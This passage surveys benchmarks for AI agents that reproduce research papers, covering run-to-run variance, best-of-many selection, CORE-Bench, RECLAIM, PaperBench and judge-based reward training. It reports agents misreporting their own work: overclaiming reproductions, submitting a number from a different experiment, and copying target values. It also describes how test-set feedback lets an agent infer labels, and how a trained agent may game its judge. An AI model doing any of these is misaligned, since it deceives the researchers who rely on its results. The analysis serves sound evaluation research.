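An agent adds randomness of its own, because one different word from its language model can lead to a different command and then to a different experiment. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the effect of this randomness in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects, with automated tests that decide whether an agent has resolved each issue. They combined three models with two harnesses and two settings for randomness, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every issue, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

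The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. The variation remained even at a "temperature" of zero, where the model should always choose the most likely next word. Rounding errors, and the way a server processes several requests together, can change which word is ranked most likely. In one pair of runs at this setting, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then phrased its next sentence slightly differently. One run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program, while the other searched a whole folder and solved the task.

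To find out how many runs a comparison needs, let σ be the standard deviation between runs and Δ the difference to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard formula for the number of runs per agent:

$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{(Z_{\alpha/2} + Z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

At the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two Z values add up to 2.8. With σ = 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs of each agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. Many reported improvements are about this size. *SERA* (2026), a study of how to train coding agents, puts the typical gain at 1 to 3% and reports a median standard deviation of 1.2% in its own experiments. In a case from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run, with much of that lead coming from one task. The lead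 then fell to 0.0035, with a confidence interval that included zero.

These figures are for resolving software issues and may not hold exactly for reproducing papers. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, since an early difference has more time to grow, but they did not test this. Even without extra variation, the small number of tasks is a problem. The best agent on *NatureBench* matched the published score on about 48% of 90 tasks. If we treat the tasks as a random sample, that rate has a standard error of about 5.3 percentage points. The runner-up was three tasks behind, which is only weak evidence that the best agent is better. Salunkhe and colleagues, who ran each agent once per paper, did not rank agents with similar results.

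### The best of many runs

Running an agent many times helps only if people report the average. The best run overstates an agent's ability, just as the top score among ten equally good groups did on the leaf leaderboard, and more runs make this worse. For N independent runs from a normal distribution, the expected maximum lies this many standard deviations above the mean:

$$E_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, N\, f(x)\, F(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

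Here f is the density of the standard normal distribution, and F(x) is the probability that a single run falls below x. F(x) is raised to the power N − 1 because a run at x is the best only if the other N − 1 runs all fall below it. The formula gives 1.54 for 10 runs, which is the value used for the ten groups, and about 2.5 for 100 runs.

*AIRS-Bench* tested 14 agents and started at least ten runs of each on every task, so every published score faced at least 140 attempts. On the four tasks where an agent beat the published score, it did so "in at least one run". If each attempt had only a 1% chance of doing this, the chance that at least one of 140 succeeds would be

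$$1 - 0.99^{140} \approx 0.76$$

For a single agent with ten runs it would be about 10%. The effect is smaller than it would be with 140 equal attempts, because the agents differ in ability and little more than half of the runs produced a valid submission. Most of the runs with a real chance of success probably came from the strongest agents. But beating a record with the best of so many attempts is still weaker evidence than beating it with an average run.

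On the sentence task, the agent's best run scored 93.1%, above the published 90.5%, but its average may have been lower than the published score. If 93.1% was the best of ten runs and the standard deviation was one point, the agent's average was probably around 91.6%, still above the published score. If the standard deviation was two points, the average was probably around 90.0%, and the agent usually fell short. The published score may also be the best of several runs, in which case luck raised both scores. *AIRS-Bench* averages over runs for its overall scores, so this problem mainly affects its count of beaten records.

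The best run is still a reasonable measure for somebody who can run an agent several times and tell which solutions are correct. It is misleading for somebody who needs the agent to work every time. Bjarnason and colleagues report that one agent solved 34.4% of the software tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. Two agents with the same best score can also differ greatly in reliability. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Claude Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80, but one of Qwen's other runs scored 0.10.

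A simple way to check whether an agent's best score was partly luck is to run that solution again. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), an agent searches for better ways to control spacecraft. The system first runs a fixed baseline with several seeds to measure the noise. It then reruns the agent's best result with new seeds and accepts the result only if it beats the baseline by at least two standard deviations and meets a safety requirement. Because the new runs were not selected for their high scores, they show how much of the original lead was luck.

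### Feedback from the test set

Selection can also happen within a single run. During a *NatureBench* run, the agent can submit predictions as often as it likes, and each time it receives its exact score on the test data and its best score so far. The clock stops during scoring, so submitting uses almost none of the agent's time. On a task about predicting the functions of DNA sequences, GPT-5.5 made 258 submissions, and the 220th scored best.

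An agent that uses these scores to choose between models is tuning on the test set. Suppose it submits 258 leaf models that each have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent mistakes. The standard error on 2,000 photographs is 0.67 points, so the best of the 258 would be expected to score about 91.9%, beating the published 91.0% even though it is no better than the others. Real submissions resemble one another, so the gain from luck alone would normally be smaller. But an agent can also learn from the scores. If it changes its prediction for one photograph and the accuracy rises by 0.05 points, the new label is correct. With enough submissions, it could work out the correct label for every photograph.

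*NatureBench* has a second language model check each run for this kind of gaming. A review of the riskiest tasks found that nearly all frequent submission was legitimate trial and error. But legitimate trial and error can also bias scores upward. GPT-5.5 adjusted many of its models' decision thresholds while it could see the test scores, and any of those adjustments might fit only these test examples. A small upward bias could easily turn a gap of −0.01 into a match, but it would rarely produce a surpass. Feedback also does not make up for a weak method, as GPT-5.5 still ended 14% below the published score after all its attempts.

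*AIRS-Bench* hides the test scores from the agent, which has to set aside some of its training data to compare its own models. Another solution is a second hidden test set. For the leaf task, the designers could use 1,000 photographs for feedback and keep the other 1,000 hidden. The agent would choose its final model using the first half, and the designers would score that model once on the second. Luck in the first half would then no longer raise the final score. However, the standard error would rise from 0.64 to 0.90 points, and the designers would need the published model's predictions to calculate its score on the same 1,000 photographs. They would also have to choose a winner before scoring anything on the second set. If they scored 140 runs on it and reported the best, luck would raise the reported score again.

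## Reproducing a result from what the authors released

An agent is most likely to reproduce a paper when the authors have released everything they used and somebody has already checked that the code runs. CORE-Bench, which Siegel and colleagues released in September 2024, contains only papers like this. Within about 15 months, agents went from failing most of its hardest tasks to passing nearly all of them. Agents still fail much more often than they succeed on papers whose code nobody has tried to run beforehand.

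### CORE-Bench

Siegel and colleagues chose papers from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish "capsules" that package a paper's code and data with the software needed to run them. They filtered 5,090 capsules by field, programming language and other criteria, and kept 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science. Each paper is used for three tasks of different difficulty, 270 in total, with the same questions about its results at every level. At the hardest level, the agent gets only the code, the data and the authors' README file.

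Siegel and colleagues tested the agents with their own harness, CORE-Agent, which scored 60% at the easiest level. At the hardest level, the best early score was about 20%. Princeton University's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists best results of 38% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 51% for Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025).

The benchmark's creators declared it solved in December 2025. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside their team, had rerun the hardest level with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, instead of CORE-Agent. The table shows how much this changed the scores.

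| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The hardest level has 45 test tasks, so the nine-point drop for Opus 4.1 is four tasks and could easily be chance. The gain for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks, which is much too large to be chance. The creators don't know why the harness made such a difference. One of their guesses is that Anthropic tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code.

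Carlini also found grading errors. When the three runs that set a question's prediction interval gave the same number, the interval had no width, so an answer that differed only in the last decimal place counted as wrong. Other questions were vague enough to have more than one correct answer. One task had become impossible because the paper's code downloads a dataset from an address that no longer works. After the team corrected the grades and removed that task, Opus 4.5 scored 95% and failed only two tasks. Most of these errors had gone unnoticed because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them.

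*Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports a more thorough check that found 15 tasks with errors and 20 in which an agent could take a shortcut, for example by reading the answer from an existing file. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in a corrected version, and the next four missed one each. Agents also did well on 19 new tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, and two agents solved all of them. So neither the errors nor the choice of fields explains the high scores.

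The harness still affected scores on the corrected version. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks with OpenAI's Codex but 51% with CORE-Agent. In one task, the authors' program crashed because the path to its folder was too long. With Codex, GPT-5.4 found the cause, changed one setting and ran the program again. With CORE-Agent, the same model found an empty data folder, because the links to the data were broken. It then searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment.

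These agents can save people time on real papers too. The same study had five data scientists, all among its authors, try to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, sometimes with Codex and sometimes without AI. Working without AI took them about 2.1 times as long. Five of the 25 attempts without AI hit the three-hour limit, while none of the assisted attempts did. In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the agent did all the work apart from two setup steps. Nobody had independently confirmed the correct results for these papers, so the experiment measured speed, not accuracy.

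### What a test of working code leaves out

A 95% score on CORE-Bench does not mean that agents can reproduce 95% of published papers. Let w be the share of papers whose released code and data work. An agent's success rate across all papers is then

$$P(\text{success}) = w\,P(\text{success} \mid \text{works}) + (1-w)\,P(\text{success} \mid \text{doesn't work})$$

CORE-Bench estimates only P(success | works), the agent's success rate on papers whose released code works. In the 2022 challenge for human volunteers, the share of papers that worked, w, was 18/28, or about 0.64. With that value, an agent that scores 95% on working papers would succeed on about 61% of all papers with code and data, plus any broken ones it managed to repair. Counting papers without code would lower the rate further.

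Taking papers from CodeOcean adds to the problem. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* points out that CodeOcean favours projects that are already reproducible, since researchers who publish a capsule there have packaged their software for others to run. The same paper reports that in some fields more than half of attempts to reproduce a result fail even with the original code and data. CORE-Bench also leaves out anything that takes longer than 45 minutes to run, and asks about only a few results from each paper.

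In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare a random sample of 100 papers from NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, with their code. The agent could retrieve code for only 87 of the papers, and only 8 had code that it could find for every result it traced. It reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or code that didn't match the paper's description. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged only 1.7% incorrect, so the audit seems fairly reliable. But the 8% figure is too strict as an estimate of how many papers are reproducible, because a paper can lack the code for a minor table and still have a main result that anyone can reproduce.

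### How RECLAIM sets and grades a task

RECLAIM, which Salunkhe and colleagues released in September 2026, sorts papers by what their authors released, without first checking that the code runs. The researchers sampled 1,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and had a language model look for each paper's code, data and weights. It fully verified 687 papers. Of these, 33% had all three available, which puts them in the Run tier. Another 44% lacked only the weights (Retrain), and 13% had public data but no code (Reimplement). The remaining 10% either had files that weren't freely accessible or contained no experiments. People then checked a pool of 200 papers by hand, and the final benchmark has 34 Run papers and 33 in each of the other two tiers.

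Before any agent ran, the researchers chose one result from each paper for it to reproduce. They picked the experiment that needed the least computing but still supported the paper's central claim, and set how close the agent's number had to come to the paper's. They also estimated how much computing the experiment needed and gave the agent 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours (hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip for data centres). The agent got 8 H100-hours for 59 of the papers and 96 for 12.

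One of the papers introduces SharpZO, a method for adapting image models to new tasks. It starts from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and uses prompt tuning, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only a small set of numbers that go into the model along with the input. Training normally works backwards through the network to calculate how each number should change. SharpZO only runs the model forwards, with slightly different numbers each time, and uses the differences in the results to decide how to change them. The target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs. The authors obtained this figure with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP and 16 labelled training images for each type of land.

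The agent receives the paper, its supplementary material, links to whatever the authors released, and the target number, but not the settings that produced that number. For SharpZO, it has to work out from the paper that 79.42% comes from the experiment with 16 images per class and the ViT-B/16 model. Then it has to install the software, run the training and the test, and write a report on what it did.

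A second language model, Claude Sonnet 5, audits the run. It treats the agent's report as unproven and looks in the logs for the command that produced each number. For SharpZO, it would check that the agent used the right model, the right number of training images and the full EuroSAT test set. It can recalculate an accuracy from saved predictions, but it does not rerun the experiment. It scores the run from 0 to 10, where 8 or more counts as reproduced and 6 or 7 as partial. If the agent copied 79.42% from the paper or wrote it directly into its code, the score is zero.

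Three people also graded the 396 runs that started, one person per run, without seeing the auditor's scores. Salunkhe and colleagues measure the agreement on which runs had reproduced their paper with the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of runs that both the auditor and the human accepted, FP the number that only the auditor accepted, and FN the number that only the human accepted. The F1 score was 0.82. The auditor accepted 73 runs. If the humans had also accepted 73, the two would have agreed on about 60 of them, and each would have accepted about 13 that the other rejected. The total could then be about right even if a fair number of individual verdicts were wrong. Only one person reviewed each run, so we can't tell how often two people would have disagreed with each other.

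### How many papers the agents reproduced

Salunkhe and colleagues tested four models in the same simple harness: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, and MiniMax-M2.7. Each model tried each paper once. The table shows how many papers each model reproduced.

| Agent | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33) | Reimplement (33) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (12%) | 27 |
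| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) | 13 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) | 10 |
| All four | 31 (23%) | 29 (22%) | 13 (10%) | 73 of 400 (18%) |

Agents clearly do worse without the code, as their overall success rate at the Reimplement tier is less than half that of the other two. They do hardly any worse without the weights, which is surprising because the Retrain tier requires a whole training run that they can skip in the Run tier. Only DeepSeek's rate falls from Run to Retrain, and with about 34 papers in each tier, that drop could be due to chance.

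Stronger agents differ from weaker ones more in how often they get at least a partial result than in how often they fully reproduce a paper. At the Retrain tier, Muse Spark got at least a partial result on 23 of 33 papers and fully reproduced 9, while MiniMax got at least a partial result on 9 and fully reproduced 5. Getting a method to run and produce a roughly correct number seems much easier than matching the published one.

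RECLAIM has about the same number of papers in each tier, so its overall rates don't describe the conference. Weighting DeepSeek's rates by how common each tier was among the verified papers gives

$$\frac{0.33 \times 0.41 + 0.44 \times 0.27 + 0.13 \times 0.12}{0.90} \approx 0.30$$

Testing only Run papers would have given 41%. Even 30% is probably too high for NeurIPS as a whole, because RECLAIM leaves out papers that need paid services or more than 96 H100-hours, and it favours experiments that need little compute.

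These rates may, however, be much too low for the best agents available in late 2026. Salunkhe and colleagues did not test any Claude, GPT or Gemini model because of the cost. They also used one plain harness for every model, and changing the harness nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench. The 41% is the best result among four fairly cheap agents with one attempt each, so it is weak evidence about the limit of what agents can do.

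### Why runs failed

Lack of computing time was rarely the problem. Runs that failed to reproduce their paper used an average of 29% of their computing budget. Some of the unused time may only reflect generous budgets, since an experiment that needs ten H100-hours presumably gets 32. But generous budgets can't explain the low usage on the papers that needed the most computing, where the agents used an average of 6% of their 96 hours, or about six hours, on experiments that probably needed more than 32. Only one of those 48 runs succeeded. All 396 runs cost a total of $4,835, or about $66 for each confirmed reproduction.

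A language model read the records of each run and assigned it one main outcome.

| Main outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Followed the method but missed the tolerance | 76 |
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking it | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released file | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Could not install the software | 24 |
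| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Repeated a number that came with the release | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

The count of 72 is one lower than the auditor's because one reproduced run got a different label. The cause of the 76 near misses is unclear because no person repeated the experiments on the same machines. If many of them were good reproductions that missed by chance, the true success rate would be well above 18%.

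The 63 runs that rebuilt a method without checking it are more clearly the agents' fault, and 38 of them were at the Reimplement tier. Suppose an agent has to write the code for patch-pasting, the plant scientists' method, from their paper. It could first train the baseline and check whether the accuracy matches the reported 88.0%. If the accuracy is 80%, something is wrong with the basic training code, and there is no point in adding patch-pasting yet. Agents that skip this step don't find out until the end that their result is wrong, if they notice at all, and they can't tell which part caused it. The two stronger agents made this mistake less often than the two weaker ones.

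Stronger agents measured the wrong released file at least as often as weaker ones. Authors often publish several sets of weights, and it is easy to test one that does not belong to the chosen result. The authors are partly to blame, because for seven papers the released settings file or model description gives a different setting from the paper.

Some installations failed because many software packages have no ready-made version for the type of processor in the researchers' own computers. On one paper, DeepSeek solved this by building the missing package from its source code. When the authors' scoring program then ran out of memory, DeepSeek wrote a new one and checked it against the original. On another paper, it replaced a missing package with a substitute it never tested, and the auditor disqualified the run.

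### What successful runs did differently

Most successful runs (58 of 73, or 79%) used the authors' own main script, compared with 160 of the 299 labelled failures (54%). Part of the difference reflects the tiers, since 60 of the successes were on papers with released code, where there was a script to run. When successful agents had to change the authors' code, they reported the change and showed that it did not affect the final measurement. When they had to rebuild part of a method, they checked that part against a number in the paper before starting the expensive run. A quick small-scale trial made less difference, appearing in 62% of successes and 49% of failures, perhaps because it shows only that the code runs, not that it is correct.

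Results on CORE-Bench were similar. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* reports that agents succeeded 95% of the time when they found the cause of an error and fixed it, and 68% of the time when they abandoned the authors' code and wrote their own. The gap was just as large on the 26 papers where different runs had tried both approaches, which suggests that it doesn't arise merely because agents give up on the original code when a task is hard.

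The agents' own reports don't reliably show whether a run worked. In RECLAIM, agents claimed 128 reproductions, and the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed. DeepSeek claimed only 19, although the auditor confirmed 27 of its runs. At least eight of the 73 confirmed runs were therefore unclaimed, so at least 63 of the 128 claims were wrong by the auditor's standard. Agents in the CORE-Bench study also underestimated their accuracy. Their average stated confidence was 32%, although 93% of their answers were correct. Their confidence was also no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, so it can't help a user decide which results to check.

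### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, invited the public to reproduce the papers from ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Participants chose a paper, set their own coding agent to work on it, and published a logbook of the experiments. Hugging Face's instructions for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required them to attempt a reproduction even if the authors had released no code.

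Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers during the 19-day project. A language model judged each claim. It found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and judged 266 papers, or 12%, fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was refuted or disputed. Many of the remaining claims were unresolved because files were missing or the agents had tested them only on a small scale.

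Several of the refutations were real discoveries. One paper contained a flawed theorem about robustness. Another paper's experiments were too short to reach the point where its claim stopped holding. Agents also found a paper whose code trained the model with a different formula from the one in its theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler that makes texts the same length. Abid reports that some authors have confirmed the problems and started to correct their papers.

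Because a refutation is a serious charge against a paper, the organisers told the judge model to distrust each logbook's own conclusion. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, they also rechecked every claimed refutation and rejected some. The 23% comes from the automated judging and includes disputed claims, so the share of papers with a real error is probably lower.

The scoring rules rewarded quantity. Hugging Face gave two points for each claim that an agent fully reproduced or fully refuted, and one point for a small-scale reproduction. Because full reproductions and refutations earned the same score, participants had no reason to prefer one over the other, but they could gain more by moving on to the next paper than by testing a claim thoroughly. In a forum reply to ProCreations, who came second, another user recounted the published verdicts and found that the top two participants had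 363 and 352 logbooks, or nearly 19 a day each.

According to the same recount, the judge marked 405 claims as verified in one logbook and refuted in another. One is a mathematical statement about a quantity α that can be as large as 2/3. ProCreations tested the statement at α = 2/3, with 60 settings of another quantity, and found that it failed. Another participant tested four smaller values of α with three settings and found that it held. That participant also saw a failure at 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each conclusion fitted the evidence in its logbook. A "verified" label therefore means that one agent's experiments supported the claim, and a better experiment may still refute it.

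Some logbooks record experiments that barely tested the paper. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena took on a paper about running language models on very long texts. JIghomena gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten mathematics problems and counted this as a small-scale test. Experiments like this make it hard to know how many of the unverified claims are doubtful.

*OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, describes how SAI, a smaller group co-founded by the University of Chicago professor Chenhao Tan, checked the most highly rated papers from the same conference. SAI reviewed all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks, about 0.7% of submissions. Only 104 had public code. SAI completed 105 reproductions and confirmed more than 80% of the claims in 8 papers, and more than 40% in 34. Common problems were code that would not run, missing files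 and results that did not match the paper.

These papers had passed the strictest selection at the conference, so a high reviewer rating evidently doesn't mean the released files work. The article estimates that fully reproducing one paper would cost a median of about $8,900, and that 17 papers would cost more than $100,000 each. A RECLAIM run costs about $12, largely because it tests only one result per paper and uses the cheapest experiment that supports it.

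## Rebuilding a method from the paper's text

In RECLAIM's Reimplement tier, where agents had to write a paper's software from its text, the best agent reproduced 5 of 33 papers. But a failed attempt can still contain a lot of correct work, such as a correctly implemented method that the agent trained too briefly. OpenAI's PaperBench gives credit for such work item by item, and several later tests have adopted this approach.

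### How PaperBench works

Starace and colleagues chose 20 of the most highly rated papers at ICML 2024. The agent gets a paper and an addendum in which its authors clarify vague points in the text, so it has some of the help that Raff got by writing to authors. It can search the web but can't open the authors' code or anyone else's replication. A program searched the logs for forbidden web addresses. The researchers checked its findings by hand and gave 10 of 646 runs a score of zero.

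The agent has one graphics card and, in OpenAI's experiments, up to 12 hours. It hands in a folder with its code and a script that should run all the experiments. The researchers copy the folder to a fresh machine and run the script. Only the output of this second run counts as a result, not plots left over from the agent's own session. The scripts could take up to 12 hours but finished in 5.5 minutes on average, so most submissions can't have included much of the original training.

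Each paper has its own rubric, a list of requirements arranged as a tree, which took several weeks to write with one of the paper's authors. At the top is the paper's whole contribution. Each branch splits into smaller requirements until an expert could check a single one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees end in 8,316 such items, which the agent never sees. Each item is a pass or a fail and belongs to one of three types:

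- **Code Development:** the source code appears to implement a certain step correctly.
- **Execution:** the script ran that step on the fresh machine.
- **Result Match:** the output shows a result that the paper reports.

A Result Match item can specify a comparison instead of an exact number. One published example requires only that removing a component lowers the average score in every setup. For the leaf paper, a similar item might require patch-pasting to beat the baseline, without specifying 91.0%.

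Scores pass up the tree as weighted averages. If a requirement v has children c with weights w_c, its score is

$$S(v) = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, S(c)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

The weights reflect each child's importance to the paper, not its difficulty. The score at the top is the agent's score for the paper. Even the authors' own code probably would not score 100%, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

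### A high score without a single result

Here is a very small invented rubric for the leaf paper. The baseline branch has weight 1 and the patch-pasting branch has weight 3.

| Branch | Code written | Code executed | Result matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Weight 2 | Weight 1 | Weight 1 (accuracy near 88.0%) |
| Patch-pasting | Weight 3 | Weight 1 | Weight 1 (accuracy near 91.0%) |

Suppose an agent writes all the code correctly but trains each model for only five minutes. The baseline reaches 71% and patch-pasting reaches 70%. The agent passes every item except the two results, so the baseline branch scores 3/4 and the patch-pasting branch 4/5. The total is

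$$S = \frac{1 \times 0.75 + 3 \times 0.80}{4} \approx 0.79$$

The agent gets 79% even though both accuracies are far off and patch-pasting did slightly worse than the baseline. If the script had crashed on the fresh machine before training anything, the branches would score 0.50 and 0.60, and the total would still be 57.5%.

Starace and colleagues accept this on purpose. A rubric with only result items would give both of these submissions zero, the same as an empty folder, and would show no progress until agents could finish nearly everything. The weights determine how generous the score is. If the result items carried half the weight in each branch, the first submission would get 50% instead of 79%.

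### Scores in 2025 and since

With the simplest harness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 21.0% and OpenAI's o1 averaged 13.2%. The other four models scored 6% or less. Most models often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or hit a problem they couldn't solve. A second harness removed the option of stopping and told the model to work in small steps. This raised o1 to 24.4% but lowered Claude to 16.1%, so the order of the two best models depended on the harness.

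Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. They made three attempts at each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. On three of the papers, these attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 scored 26.6%. The model was ahead at first but barely improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours. Three papers is a very small sample, and the comparison somewhat favours the people because it sets the best of three human attempts against o1's average.

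Grading one attempt by hand takes tens of hours, so a language model, o3-mini, did most of the grading for about $66 per attempt. On submissions that people had also graded, it had an F1 score of 0.83, where random guessing would get 0.49. Its accuracy was also 83%, but it must be much more accurate than that on poor submissions. If it wrongly passed 17% of all failed items, even a worthless submission would score about 17%, close to the best agent's 21%, yet three of the models scored below 5%. Its mistakes are probably on code that is nearly right, so they matter more as agents improve.

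Later scores are hard to compare with these. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) reports results on only ten of the papers, without browsing. GPT-5.2 scored one percentage point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then the company's best model on the test. The website LLM Stats lists Kimi K2.5 at 63.5% but doesn't specify whether this is for the full test or an easier version that grades only the code. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) uses all 20 papers, but with 24 hours for each and GPT-5.4 as the grader. Grading the 20 attempts costs about $832, which limits how often anyone can repeat the test.

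Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with people either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a survey from September 2026, still cites the 2025 figures and reports finding no later ones. The human lead over o1 is therefore weak evidence about agents in late 2026, which use far stronger models.

### Grading only the code, or removing only part of it

The easier version, PaperBench Code-Dev, skips the run on the fresh machine and grades only the Code Development items. Grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66, and the agent doesn't need a graphics card. But the test no longer checks whether the code runs, the training works or the results support the paper, so both invented submissions for the leaf paper would get 100%.

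With the same harness, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so differences in the code score account for about 23% (0.48 squared) of the variation in the full score.

The code score also depends heavily on the software around the model. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tested o3-mini on five of the papers and reported the best of three attempts. The model scored 17.9% with a basic harness and 42.3% with PaperCoder, which was designed for writing code from papers. When PaperCoder also supplied working code from related papers, the score rose to 53.2%. With the basic harness, the extra code added 24 points on one paper and nothing on another.

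AutoExperiment, which deletes functions from working code, still runs the experiment and checks the result, but the agent has less code to write. According to *From Reproduction to Replication*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, the agent also gets the paper and the command that runs the experiment, and the test compares the agent's result with that of the complete code. Failures are easier to interpret than in PaperBench because the rest of the program is known to work, so a wrong result probably comes from the new functions. Comparing against a fresh run also avoids relying on a published score that may have been lucky.

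Even agents built on the best models did much worse when more functions were missing, and they relied more on the paper's text. Filling gaps is still much easier than starting from scratch, because the remaining code shows how the authors organised the data and what each missing function has to return.

### When the agent sets its own targets

In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) gave Codex with GPT-5.4 four papers on using machine learning to solve or discover equations in physics. They ran the agent three times on each paper and did not allow it to use the original authors' code. All 12 runs finished, and together they matched all 158 targets the agent recorded.

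The agent followed a workflow called Paper-replication, in which it first lists the paper's claims as targets and writes down how it will judge each one. Then it writes the code and runs it through a program that records every command and output. A target counts as matched only if the agent can point to a successful run, a written comparison with the paper and a place in its final report. Automated checks enforce these rules and reject any file identical to one of the paper's own figures. If the agent stops early, it receives a prepared message to reopen its files and continue.

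This is a sensible way to keep an agent from claiming success too early, but the agent still chooses its own targets. On one paper, it recorded 8 targets in each of two runs and 25 in the third, because there it counted the panels of a figure separately. On another, it chose the same type of rule in all three runs for only 5 of 11 claims. In some runs it required a number to match, where in others it required only the general pattern.

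Hans and Bilionis therefore added a check that the agent couldn't influence. They took 13 numerical results from three of the papers, set a fixed error limit for each, and applied these limits to all three runs. Of the 39 results, 37 were within their limits. The other two had counted as matched during the runs, although their errors were 4.8% against a limit of 1% and 16.4% against a limit of 10%.

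A rate of 37 in 39 is still very good, and much better than agents did on RECLAIM or PaperBench. Contamination could have helped, since three of the four papers date from 2016 or 2017 and are famous in their field. The agent could also send large jobs to a university cluster.

Even when all the runs passed, they differed in accuracy. One paper recovers a coefficient of an equation from data, and the agent's errors in the three runs were 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%. All are below the 10% limit, but the largest is about 500 times the smallest. Papers of this kind often leave out the random seeds and the exact training samples, so some spread is unavoidable.

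### Replication as a training reward

Rubrics can also be used to train agents. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built Replica, a collection of 310 tasks drawn from 100 papers. They blank out one results figure in each task, and the agent has to reproduce it from the rest of the paper. The agent has 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics card, so it often has to run a smaller version of the experiment.

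Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the rubric focuses on the paper's claims rather than details such as the range of an axis. A GPT-5.5 agent then judges the result by comparing the new figure with the original and reading the code, which it can also rerun. It gives scores between 0 and 1 for the look of the figure, support for the claim, faithfulness to the experiment, use of computing time, and honesty. The final score is the average of these.

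Falck and colleagues used this score as the reward in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, to plan the work and gave it Codex as a tool, so that a much larger model writes most of the code. Before training, this combination did worse than every other agent they tested. After training on 242 machine-learning tasks, the agent, which they named Faraday, beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of those tasks. It also beat both on 60% of 68 tasks it had not trained on, taken from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

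The same judge supplied the training reward and the final scores, so Faraday may partly have learned what this judge likes. Human opinion is the natural check. Falck and colleagues had experts rank attempts at the same task and measured the agreement with Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

C is the number of pairs of attempts that two rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. The judge and the experts had a τ of 0.19, which means they agreed on about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Two experts had a τ of 0.30, agreeing on about 65%. The researchers had picked tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed most, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. Even so, experts evidently don't share a clear idea of what a good replication is, at least when the experiment has to be scaled down to fit into an hour.

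In a second study, experts preferred Faraday's attempt to those of both rivals in 29 of 41 cases. If all three were equally good, we would expect about 14. But the judge had already given Faraday a large advantage in these cases, and Falck and colleagues point out that they don't show whether people would prefer Faraday on average. There is strong evidence that the training raised the judge's score, and suggestive but much weaker evidence that it produced better replications.

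### PaperBenchX

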